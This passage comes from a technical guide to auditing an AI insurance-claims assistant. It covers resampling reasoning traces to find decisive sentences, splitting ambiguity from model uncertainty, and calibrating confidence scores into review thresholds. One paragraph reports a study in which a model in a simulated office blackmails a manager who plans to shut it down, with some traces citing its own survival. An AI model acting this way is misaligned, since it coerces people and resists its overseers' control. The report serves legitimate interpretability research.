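| 3. "The deterioration clause excludes the worn tiles, not the ceiling." | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4. "Wait, the tiles might still matter." | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
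| 5. "But rain ruined the ceiling, so the claim is payable." | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The share before a sentence is the average of the shares after every sentence that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities. Sentence 3 raised "pay" from 0.55 to 0.95, so some other possible sentences would have lowered it. If the model reads the clause this way half the time, the other half can lead to payment only 15% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55. Even if the other sentences never led to payment, the probability of this reading could be at most 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, so the model would write something else after the same first two sentences at least 42% of the time.

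By sentence 5 the decision looks certain, but the share of 0.99 is conditional on sentence 3, as is the token probability of "pay" in the letter. The share would be just as high if the model had misread the policy in sentence 3. Someone who reads only the end of the trace can't distinguish this run from one where "pay" had a share of 0.99 from the start.

Continuations need a token limit high enough for the model to reach a decision. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a first experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens, in which reasoning seemed to make a model less likely to settle on a wrong answer. But of the 35 reasoning outputs without a decision, 31 had hit the limit before the reasoning finished. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no output was cut off and the apparent benefit disappeared.

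### Forking Paths Analysis

The method goes back to Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, who cut the text at every token. Their procedure, Forking Paths Analysis, has four steps:

1. Generate one text, the *base path*, by always taking the likeliest token, and record the probabilities of the alternatives at each position.
2. At each position, take up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. Put each one in place and sample 30 continuations from there.
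3. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation.
4. Average the answers at each position, weighting each token by its probability. The result is the *outcome distribution* at that position.

A *forking token* is one that would have led to a very different outcome distribution if the model had drawn a probable alternative instead. Bigelow and colleagues looked for such tokens in two ways. They fitted a statistical model that divides the curve into straight segments and tests for an abrupt change between them. They also estimated a survival rate, the probability of writing the whole text without drawing a token that would greatly shift the outcome. Small risks add up, so if 20 positions each carry a 5% risk, the survival rate is only 36%.

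They applied both to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, on about 30 questions per task:

| Task | Texts with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a flipped coin (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
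| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories with two permitted endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

One HotpotQA question, which depended on identifying an American actress from her date of birth, closely resembles the auditor's problem. At the first token, the leading answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, but the model's certainty was only about 40%. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia Sara", who was born in a different year, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with her name. The token probability of the final answer and the model's stated confidence when asked were both close to 100% for Mia Sara. Rerunning the question from the start 300 times was the only one of the simpler measures that still favoured Robin Tunney.

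Some forks came at words that seem to have no bearing on the answer. In one mathematics problem, the likely result depended on whether the model opened a bracket for an optional remark. Improbable tokens were no more likely than others to be forks, and many of the clearest forks were at high-probability tokens. Searching for positions where the probability is spread over several tokens doesn't work well either, because the choice is often between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's" (*Reasoning Pattern Matters*, 2025). Sampling continuations from each option shows whether the choice affects the answer.

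The survival rates are less convincing than the abrupt changes. Each time the model passes a token that could have diverted it to another answer, the share of continuations that reach its eventual answer should rise a little. A survival rate of 0.20 on CoinFlip would require a substantial rise along the text, but Bigelow and colleagues describe most CoinFlip curves as flat. Some of the apparent forks may be noise, because each alternative has only 30 continuations. The published formula also weights each sampled continuation by its probability, so a single likely continuation can dominate the estimate.

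### Telling a jump from noise

Noise can also produce jumps in the auditor's curve. Suppose the true share of "pay" stays at 0.55 throughout a 40-sentence trace. With 20 continuations per cut, neighbouring estimates would differ by 0.30 or more about 8% of the time, so the curve would have about three such jumps by chance.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tried to solve this without a huge number of samples. When they drew 1,000 continuations for each alternative on two questions, the curve was smooth except for a few sharp jumps. The remaining variation shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as it would if each continuation were an independent draw. Neighbouring positions therefore mostly measure the same thing, and a program can pool them as long as it doesn't pool across a fork. Their model does this in three stages:

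1. It divides the text into segments at the points where the answer counts change, with a penalty for each extra segment.
2. Within each segment, it averages neighbouring counts and gives nearer ones more weight.
3. It chooses the penalty and the width of the averaging by testing which values best predict samples that it has set aside.

Suppose six neighbouring cuts around sentence 3, with 20 continuations each, give "pay" 11, 12, 10, 19, 18 and 20 times. A single segment would put the share at 0.75, which fits none of the cuts well. A break after the third cut gives a share of 33/60 = 0.55 before it and 57/60 = 0.95 after it. The penalty keeps the program from adding another break for the drop from 12 to 10.

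For one of the two questions with 1,000 samples, the paper plots a smoothed curve from 20 samples at every second token. The curve showed the same forks with 1% of the samples. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had also developed their model on those two questions. The main test compared smaller samples with a reference of 200 samples, on 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. With Llama-3-8B and a cut at every fourth token, smoothing five samples per position was as good as having five times as many. Smoothing 30 samples was as good as having 3.3 times as many, and smoothing 100 gave no improvement.

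Smoothing helps least at the largest forks. It improved accuracy near jumps of at least 0.10, but not at 0.15, and at 0.20 the raw counts were slightly more accurate. The jump at sentence 3 is 0.40, so the auditor would do better to draw more continuations on either side of it. Spacing the cuts widely also increases error near a fork. With 30 samples, the error there (half the sum of the differences between the shares) rose from 0.067 with a cut at every fourth token to 0.159 with a cut at every sixteenth. The model's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the development questions, and the paper advises against using them. It also states that an AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

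### Sentences that change the outcome

Sampling at every token is impractical for long reasoning traces, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled at every sentence in *Thought Anchors*. They used ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they chose one correct and one incorrect trace and drew 100 continuations at each sentence.

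Comparing the shares before and after a sentence understates its effect, because many continuations from before the sentence go on to express the same idea in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose next sentence *T* differed in meaning from the original sentence *S*:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

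Here *A* is the answer after *S*, *A′* is the answer after a different sentence, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. If the claims assistant reads the clause as in sentence 3 half the time, the filter lowers the "pay" share being compared with 0.95 from 0.55 to 0.15. With answers grouped into "pay" and everything else, the importance rises from 0.69 to 2.13.

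Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller effects because the earlier text had usually already determined them. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence began a conversion to decimal. Most continuations from that point reached the right answer, 19.

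*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to decisions, including whether to interview a job applicant. They argue that a single trace is not enough to show what caused a decision. In the résumé task, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already led to rejection. Remarks that the applicant's previous job was more senior did make rejection more likely.

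A stated reason can also have little effect on the decision. In a simulated office where a model finds material it could use to blackmail a manager who plans to shut it down, some traces mention the model's own survival. Macar and colleagues resampled until that idea no longer appeared later in the text. Removing it took about one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant paid because of its reading of the clause likewise has to check that the same reading doesn't return later.

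Some decisions have no fork. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added longer and longer portions of each trace to a prompt without the hint. The share of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A gradual rise therefore doesn't rule out a strong outside influence. Both studies also chose questions on which the model's answers varied, so we can't tell from them how common forks are in decisions that nearly always come out the same.

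### Forcing an answer at each cut

It takes less compute to end the reasoning at each cut and make the model answer immediately. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models. Confidence in the eventual answer often rose in a single step, after 13–23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Later rechecking and phrases of doubt, like sentence 4 in the claim example, barely changed the answer.

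The researchers had dropped traces in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5, so each remaining trace was bound to show a substantial rise somewhere. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in arithmetic problems, models settled on an answer only near the end of the trace. It used a stricter definition, counting a correct answer as settled only if no later cut gave a wrong one.

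Forced answers show what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point, while continuations show where its reasoning is likely to lead. In the binary-digits problem, forced answers did not reveal the importance of the thirteenth sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence started.

### Practical limits

Resampling takes a lot of computation. Forking Paths Analysis used about a million tokens per base path, and sampling 100 continuations at every sentence of an average trace in *Thought Anchors* would require more than 14,000. An auditor who expects one large jump can first cut the trace in the middle and then keep halving the stretch that contains the jump, which takes about six cuts for 40 sentences. This method can miss a rise that a later fall cancels. The auditor should then measure the largest jump again with fresh continuations, because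 chance probably inflated the first measurement.

If a model doesn't continue supplied text, a user can paste the unfinished reasoning into a new message and ask the model to complete it, but this changes the prompt and may change the shares. Hidden reasoning is also hard to replay. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Fable 5.1 can reject a block of hidden reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it.

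If only the letter was saved, every cut may come after the decision. The curve would then be close to 1 from the first line, and we could learn nothing about sentence 3 from it. A summary of the reasoning can't adequately replace the original, because the model didn't write its letter as a continuation of the summary. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report that the entropy of trained assistants' next-token probabilities was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere.

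Sentences an auditor writes have the same problem. In the blackmail experiments, sentences written by people or other models had small and inconsistent effects, while sentences the model had produced at that point, with the same intended meaning, had much larger ones. So to see what would have followed from a stricter reading of the clause, the auditor should sample continuations from the end of sentence 2 until the assistant itself writes that reading, and then restart from there.

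## Separating an ambiguous question from an uncertain model

A jump like the one at sentence 3 shows where the assistant chose a reading of the deterioration clause, but not whether the policy left that choice open. Suppose the assistant pays the claim in half of its reruns and refuses it in the other half. Both decisions are defensible if the policy doesn't define "storm damage", but half the letters are wrong if the policy defines the term in a schedule that the assistant doesn't understand. The assistant could write identical letters in either case.

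If the term has no definition, someone has to decide what it means, and checking the letters more carefully won't help. If it already has one, someone has to check the decision against it.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the answer shares alone can't distinguish these cases. They give each question a reference distribution $p^*$ over its correct answers, and define the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p^*$ and the model's shares. If the policy supports both decisions equally, the assistant's even split matches $p^*$ and the error is 0. If only "pay" is right, the error is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Entropy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the assistant's shares. The auditor therefore needs more information, such as how the shares change with the input.

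### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An undefined policy term causes *aleatoric* uncertainty, while a definition that the assistant doesn't understand causes *epistemic* uncertainty. Training can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) treats variation between sampling runs as a mixture of both.

The line between an ambiguous question and an uncertain model depends on what the analyst holds fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks aleatoric until somebody knows the coin's exact physical state and can predict the result. Similarly, an assistant that can only read the file can't resolve the term "storm damage", but one that can ask the insurer might resolve it with a single question.

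Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit conversational systems badly. They also show that researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple cases. Suppose a model has ruled out every hypothesis except two, that an event is certain and that it is impossible. Definitions based on disagreement between the remaining hypotheses put epistemic uncertainty at its maximum, while those based on the number of remaining hypotheses put it near zero because only two are left. It is more useful for the auditor to ask what action would settle the claim than which kind of uncertainty it involves.

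### The clarification method

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, change the input to find out. A paraphrase keeps the meaning the same, whereas each of their changes restricts the question to one meaning. For the ceiling claim, the method would work like this:

1. Write a *clarification* for each plausible reading. One could state that storm damage includes rain entering through tiles already out of place, and another that it doesn't.
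2. Add each clarification to the original input and run the assistant several times in fresh contexts.
3. Calculate the share of each decision under each reading.
4. Average the shares over the readings, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and compute the entropy of that average.
5. Compute the entropy under each reading separately and average these values. Subtract the result from the total.

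If $p_c$ is the set of decision shares under reading *c*, and $w_c$ is the reading's weight, the split is

$$H\Big(\sum_c w_c\,p_c\Big)=\underbrace{\sum_c w_c\,H(p_c)}_{\text{within readings}}+\underbrace{I(Y;C)}_{\text{between readings}}$$

The last term is the *mutual information* between the decision *Y* and the reading *C*. It measures how much learning the reading would reduce uncertainty about the decision. With two equally likely readings and only "pay" and "refuse" as decisions, the split could come out in these ways:

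| "Pay" under the generous reading | "Pay" under the strict reading | Total | Within readings | Between readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, clarifying what the term means settles the decision. In the second row, clarifying the term makes no difference, so someone has to check the answer. The third row requires both clarifying the term and checking the answer. In the last row, the assistant always pays, and the method can't show whether it should.

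Small samples exaggerate the part between readings, because the share of each decision varies from reading to reading by chance. With two readings, two evenly split decisions and ten letters per reading, the excess averages about 0.025 nats. With five readings, three decisions and five letters per reading, it averages roughly 0.16 nats. Shuffling the decisions among the readings and recalculating gives an estimate of the excess to expect from chance.

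Hou and colleagues tested whether the part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between readings could identify ambiguous inputs. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, and AmbigInst, a set of instructions they had designed to contain obvious ambiguities. GPT-3.5 gave ten answers per input. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications for AmbigQA, and GPT-3.5 wrote them for AmbigInst.

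| Method | AUROC, AmbigQA | AUROC, AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model about ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Part between readings | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Part between readings, using the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Semantic entropy hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones on AmbigQA, as expected if it mixes the question's ambiguity with the model's uncertainty. The bottom row suggests that finding the right interpretations is the hardest step. Someone who knows the policy could find them for a single claim, and may well do it better than a model.

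An auditor can also clarify one component at a time. Clarifying only the policy term would show whether that term causes the split, and clarifying only the instruction on when to refer a claim would show whether that part of the insurer's prompt does.

### Where the split misleads

The assistant's mistakes can hide ambiguity. If it overlooks the surveyor's remark about the slipped tiles, it will pay under both readings, and the part between them will be zero. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (*From Answers to Interpretations*, 2026) call this suppression. They also describe the opposite problem, inflation, where a difference in wording leads the model to give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing. To guard against inflation, the auditor can word each reading in several ways and pool the letters for that reading before making the split.

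Nahum and colleagues kept the questions and clarifications fixed and replaced the answering model with a smaller one from the same family. On AmbigQA, this lowered the AUROC for detecting ambiguity by up to 0.042. The score therefore depends partly on the answering model's knowledge.

In their alternative, a model writes clarifications of the question instead of answers. A second step groups the clarifications that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy over the groups. An optional step estimates how plausible each reading is. The version with this step had an average AUROC of 0.633 across factual questions, questions about images and text-to-SQL, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. Most of the gain came from text-to-SQL and images, and the two approaches almost tied on AmbigQA. The new method also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

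An AUROC of 0.633 is still low, so for a single claim the score would be no substitute for reading the policy.

The right version depends on the auditor's purpose. Two readings of "storm damage" might both lead to payment on this claim because the tiles turn out to have been sound. The readings alone would still show the ambiguity, which is useful to whoever drafts the next policy. To find out whether the ambiguity affects this householder, the auditor also needs the decisions.

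Some questions have several right answers under a single reading. Suppose the policy lets the insurer choose between repairing the ceiling and paying cash, and the assistant chooses each half the time. The question needs no clarification, so all 0.69 nats of entropy fall within the one reading and look like a lack of knowledge.

### Iterative prompting

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) presents *iterative prompting*, a method designed for questions like this. It puts an earlier answer into the prompt and asks the question again. The idea, as Tomov and colleagues explain, is that a model that has learned the answer is less likely to change it after seeing a wrong one. An assistant that has learned that the insurer may repair or pay cash should keep giving each answer as often as before, while an uncertain one may copy the answer in the prompt.

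Kang and colleagues give the score as a mutual information between answers:

$$I(Q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q\,\big\|\,Q^{\otimes}\big)$$

Here *Q* is the joint distribution of successive answers, and $Q^{\otimes}$ is what that distribution would be if the answers were independent. Suppose two assistants each choose repair half the time. The first still chooses repair half the time whichever answer the prompt contains, so its score is 0. The second repeats the answer in the prompt 80% of the time, so its score is 0.19. An assistant that always repeated the answer would score 0.69.

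An assistant that always switched to the other option would score 0.69 too, but it might switch because it knows both are allowed. Copying is also ambiguous evidence, because a model may defer to text in its prompt for reasons other than ignorance. An assistant that mistakenly pays every time scores 0 because its answers never vary.

Kang and colleagues and Ou and colleagues both list this method as black-box, and an auditor can estimate the score by counting decisions across repeated runs. With three possible decisions, the auditor needs one set of runs with the ordinary prompt and one set for each decision added to the prompt. At 20 runs per set, that is 80 runs. Tomov and colleagues instead supplied the answers and read the model's probabilities for them, which requires grey-box access.

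### Tests on questions with several answers

To test common uncertainty measures, Tomov and colleagues built versions of two question sets with a reference distribution for each question. The sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. They compared these with TriviaQA, where each question has one answer. Their measure of success is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in base and instruct versions:

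| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small neural network trained on internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Every measure, including iterative prompting, did much worse when questions had several answers. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Moving from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version raised the result for semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know the answers and guess widely, so their entropy still reflects ignorance.

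These results are less of a problem for an auditor who wants to catch wrong decisions. They show how well a score predicts error, which the researchers defined as a model's departure from a reference distribution. They built each distribution by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with key words from the question. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. A model that always answered "oxygen" would always be right, but its error would be about 2.2 nats because it never gave the other two answers.

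Two other text collections gave similar reference distributions, so the choice of Wikipedia probably matters little. This doesn't show that an answer mentioned more often is more defensible. The proof about answer shares doesn't depend on the counts, and it remains the stronger reason not to interpret entropy as ignorance when a question may have several answers. The proof also doesn't rule out clarification, which compares answer shares under different inputs. The experiments didn't test that method because the researchers chose questions that clarification can't resolve.

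### A model that always picks the same reading

An ambiguous question can also produce no spread in the answers. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruct models fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were right. If the claims assistant always chooses the generous reading, it will answer "pay" on every rerun, and both semantic entropy and iterative prompting will give a score of 0.

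Clarification can expose the silent choice because it makes the assistant consider the strict reading. Here is an invented result with 20 runs per input:

| Input | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 20 | 0 |
| With the generous reading | 20 | 0 |
| With the strict reading | 1 | 19 |

The two clarified inputs together have an entropy of 0.69 nats, 0.59 of which comes from the difference between the readings. The original claim has an entropy of 0. The formula's total covers only the clarified inputs, so the auditor should also rerun the original. Here, the comparison shows that the assistant consistently behaves as if the policy contained the generous definition.

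This works only if the clarifications include the strict reading. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that a clarifying model can miss relevant readings or invent spurious ones. If the insurer has the same assistant write the clarifications, the assistant may leave out the reading it never adopts. It is safer to have a claims handler or a different model write them.

### Comparison with human disagreement

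An auditor could also give the file to several handlers and have them decide independently. If they disagree, the policy may be unclear. This evidence doesn't depend on the assistant's habits, and it is most useful when the assistant's letters all agree, because those letters then give no sign that another reading exists.

Kang and colleagues count conflicting labels from human annotators as aleatoric uncertainty, but people also disagree because some have missed a fact. One handler might refuse because of the endorsement on old roofs while four others overlook it. The 4–1 split would then come from a mistake, and the minority would be right. Handlers should therefore record the clause they relied on and how they read it.

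Agreement among people can also be misleading. Hou and colleagues quote AmbigQA, which describes its ambiguities as "sometimes subtle" and often apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. Handlers who skim the file may all agree because none noticed the ambiguity. Even if they read carefully, five handlers who agree are a small sample, as are five matching reruns.

A score can predict human disagreement without separating ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). In their position paper, Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which scores meant to measure epistemic uncertainty predicted disagreement between annotators about as well as scores meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The rank correlations between the two kinds of score ranged from 0.8 to 0.999.

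The auditor can learn more by applying the clarification method to the handlers. Suppose ten handlers decide the claim under each reading. All ten pay under the generous reading, and nine refuse under the strict one. About three quarters of the total entropy then lies between the readings, which is good evidence that the wording causes most of the disagreement. This result doesn't show which reading the insurer should adopt. An even split among handlers also doesn't mean that the assistant should pay half of all such claims, because householders with the same policy and the same damage would then get different decisions by chance.

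## Turning the evidence into a rule for acting

The evidence on a claim may include reruns, stated confidences and results from altered files. To act on this evidence across thousands of claims, the insurer needs one score per claim and a rule for deciding whether to send the letter or pass the claim to a person.

### A comparison of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang ran their 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA were open-ended, and TruthfulQA was in multiple-choice form. Methods that compare answers got five samples per question at temperature 1, and GPT-5.1 marked the open-ended answers. The table gives the range of average AUROC within each type of method:

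| Type of method | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.70–0.77 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Stated confidence aggregated over five runs | 0.79–0.83 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Comparison of reruns, including altered inputs | 0.76–0.78 | 0.69 (semantic entropy only) |
| Comparison of written reasoning | 0.70–0.76 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Arguments for each option (T3) | Not tested | 0.86 |
| Several agents that discuss or argue | 0.72–0.79 | 0.73–0.77 |
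| Hybrid of several signals | 0.78–0.83 | 0.77 (SteerConf), 0.86 (UF) |

Aggregating over five runs improved all four formats for stating confidence, on both kinds of question. Part of the gain probably comes from agreement between the runs, since Wang and Zhang report that a few inconsistent answers can noticeably lower the aggregated score. A single request in the VPD format, where the probabilities must add up to 1, reached 0.77 on open-ended questions, which is about as good as comparing five reruns and takes far fewer calls.

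The case of an insurer with three permitted decisions is closer to the multiple-choice column, where the two best methods both use the fixed list of options. T3 has the model write a case for every option, then give probabilities with all the cases in view. For the ceiling claim, the model would first write the best arguments for paying, refusing and referring, so its estimates wouldn't depend on a one-sided letter. UF combines the entropy of the sampled answers with a test of how firmly the model holds to an option, which replaces the option the model chose with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model picks that option again.

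T3 can make the decision itself worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 66% of the questions correctly with T3 and 78% with an ordinary prompt, perhaps because the arguments for wrong options distracted it. The insurer could keep the ordinary decision and take only the probability from T3, but the benchmark didn't test that combination.

Small differences in these results aren't a good reason to choose one method over another. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the CoQA questions right, which leaves roughly 25 wrong answers, and an AUROC based on so few wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.04. The averages are steadier because they cover twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the best method still changed from model to model.

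The datasets also leave out much of what a claims assistant does. Wang and Zhang list multi-turn conversations, agents and tool use as future work. No question came with a long policy or allowed a referral, and every kind of error counted the same. CoQA comes closest to a claim file because its answers depend on a supplied text. Most methods had a lower AUROC on it than on TriviaQA or HotpotQA.

### Combined scores

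Combining signals doesn't guarantee a better score. BSDetector weights agreement between samples at 0.7 and the model's own verdict at 0.3, counting "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. Its average AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.776, no better than comparing reruns alone. DiNCo reached 0.817 and SteerConf 0.826.

DiNCo is designed for models that state high confidence in several answers that can't all be right. It divides the confidence in the chosen answer *y* by the total given to that answer and its rivals:

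$$C_{\text{norm}}(y)=\frac{c(y)}{\max\big(1,\;c(y)+\sum_j w_j\,c(y_j)\big)}$$

Here $c$ is stated confidence and $w_j$ is the weight of rival $y_j$. Suppose the assistant gives "pay" a confidence of 0.9, but also gives "refuse" 0.8 and "refer" 0.5. The three decisions exclude each other, so both rivals have a weight of 1 and the confidences add up to 2.2. The confidence in "pay" falls to 0.9/2.2 = 0.41. DiNCo then averages this with the answer share, so if "pay" has a share of 0.8, the final score is (0.41 + 0.8)/2 = 0.60.

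For open-ended questions, an NLI model sets the weights. If two rivals are "refuse" and "decline", each gets about half weight, so the same idea isn't counted twice. A rival that doesn't contradict the answer, such as "pay in full", gets a weight near 0. The divisor is never below 1, which keeps weak rivals from raising the score. A confidence of 0.6 with rivals totaling 0.1 stays at 0.6 instead of rising to 0.86.

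*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), which introduced DiNCo, reports that five rival answers and five samples gave better calibration than answer shares from as many as 100 samples. In the main comparison, DiNCo used 32% more computation than answer shares. Wang and Zhang tested a simplified version in which the model gives all the candidates and their confidences in response to one prompt. A model that writes the numbers side by side may already adjust them against each other, so their 0.817 is only indirect evidence about the original method.

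DiNCo can't correct an error that the assistant makes every time. If the assistant always overlooks the endorsement on old roofs, it might give "pay" a confidence of 0.95, "refuse" 0.10 and "refer" 0.05. The wrong decision to pay would then have a normalised confidence of 0.86, an answer share of 1 and a combined score of 0.93.

SteerConf prompts the model with the same question under several instructions, from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how steady those confidences are and by the share of responses that give the most common answer. Neither multiplier can exceed 1, so the score can't exceed the average confidence. With GPT-5-mini on CoQA, the scores differed from accuracy by an average of 44 percentage points. Wang and Zhang think the model responded too strongly to the most cautious instruction. The AUROC was still 0.78, so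 the scores were useful for ranking answers but unreliable as probabilities.

### Calibrating a score on checked claims

The insurer can turn any such score into a probability by checking a sample of claims. Suppose handlers check 500 randomly chosen claims without seeing the assistant's letters:

| Score | Claims | Right decisions | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 250 | 235 | 0.94 |
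| 0.7 to 0.9 | 120 | 102 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80 | 52 | 0.65 |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 21 | 0.42 |

The ceiling claim's score of 0.60 would become 0.65. The sample has to be random, because one drawn from complaints would contain an unusual share of errors. The handlers also have to mark the decision as a whole. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) cautions that a score calibrated for tokens isn't automatically calibrated for a document. Claims that the policy doesn't clearly decide should go in a separate pile for whoever can rule on its wording.

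With fewer checked claims, fitting a formula is safer than filling a table. Temperature scaling fits one number that stretches or shrinks all the scores without changing their order. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried it on GPT-4.1's stated confidence. They measured the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Scaling reduced ECE from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA, so fitting one number isn't always enough.

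Their own method also uses the assistant's record on similar cases:

1. Compute existing scores for each labelled question, such as semantic entropy.
2. Use embeddings to find the 20 most similar questions in a separate labelled set.
3. Record how similar those 20 are and which of them the model answered correctly.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict from all these figures whether the answer is right.

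For the ceiling claim, the classifier's input would show that the assistant had often been wrong on earlier claims about worn roofs, even if all ten letters now agreed. The classifier is therefore one of the few methods that could catch a repeated error, provided handlers had already found the error in similar claims and the similarity measure could retrieve those claims.

Mbacke and colleagues tested it on three GPT-4.1 models and four question sets. It had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations, beating the better of stated confidence and rerun comparison by 0.013 to 0.074, and was 0.004 behind in the other. Its ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.040. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers report the best AUROC and the best ECE separately, and the two may come from different classifiers.

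The scores in the main test required 21 answers per question. When the classifier had only one answer, the confidence stated for that answer and the similar questions, the AUROC for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA fell from 0.782 to 0.667. Each test set also had between 4,326 and 10,000 questions, far more labelled cases than most insurers will have.

The comparison with APRICOT, the predictor that Ulmer and colleagues train on the question and answer text, is harder to trust. In one case APRICOT had an ECE of 0.966, which is only possible if it assigned almost no confidence to answers that were nearly all right. That looks more like a fault in the set-up than a weakness of the idea. Mbacke and colleagues call the comparison fair because neither method was tuned for each task, but they chose their own classifier's settings by running a search on each task.

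### A threshold from costs

A calibrated probability lets the insurer compare the cost of sending a letter with the cost of checking it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. The financial-documents paper adds that reviewers make mistakes too. If *q* is the probability that the decision is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and $r_H$ the probability of an error after review, then sending the letter costs $(1-q)L$ on average and reviewing it costs $c+r_HL$. Review is cheaper when

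$$q < 1-r_H-\frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a wrong letter costs £1,000, a review costs £60, and 4% of reviewed claims still come out wrong. The threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.90. For the ceiling claim, with a probability of 0.65, sending the letter would cost £350 on average and review would cost £100. On the 500 checked claims, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Coverage (letters sent unreviewed) | Accuracy of those letters | Expected cost |
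|---|---|---|---|
| Send every letter | 100% | 82% | £90,000 |
| Send if the score is 0.7 or more | 74% | 91% | £46,000 |
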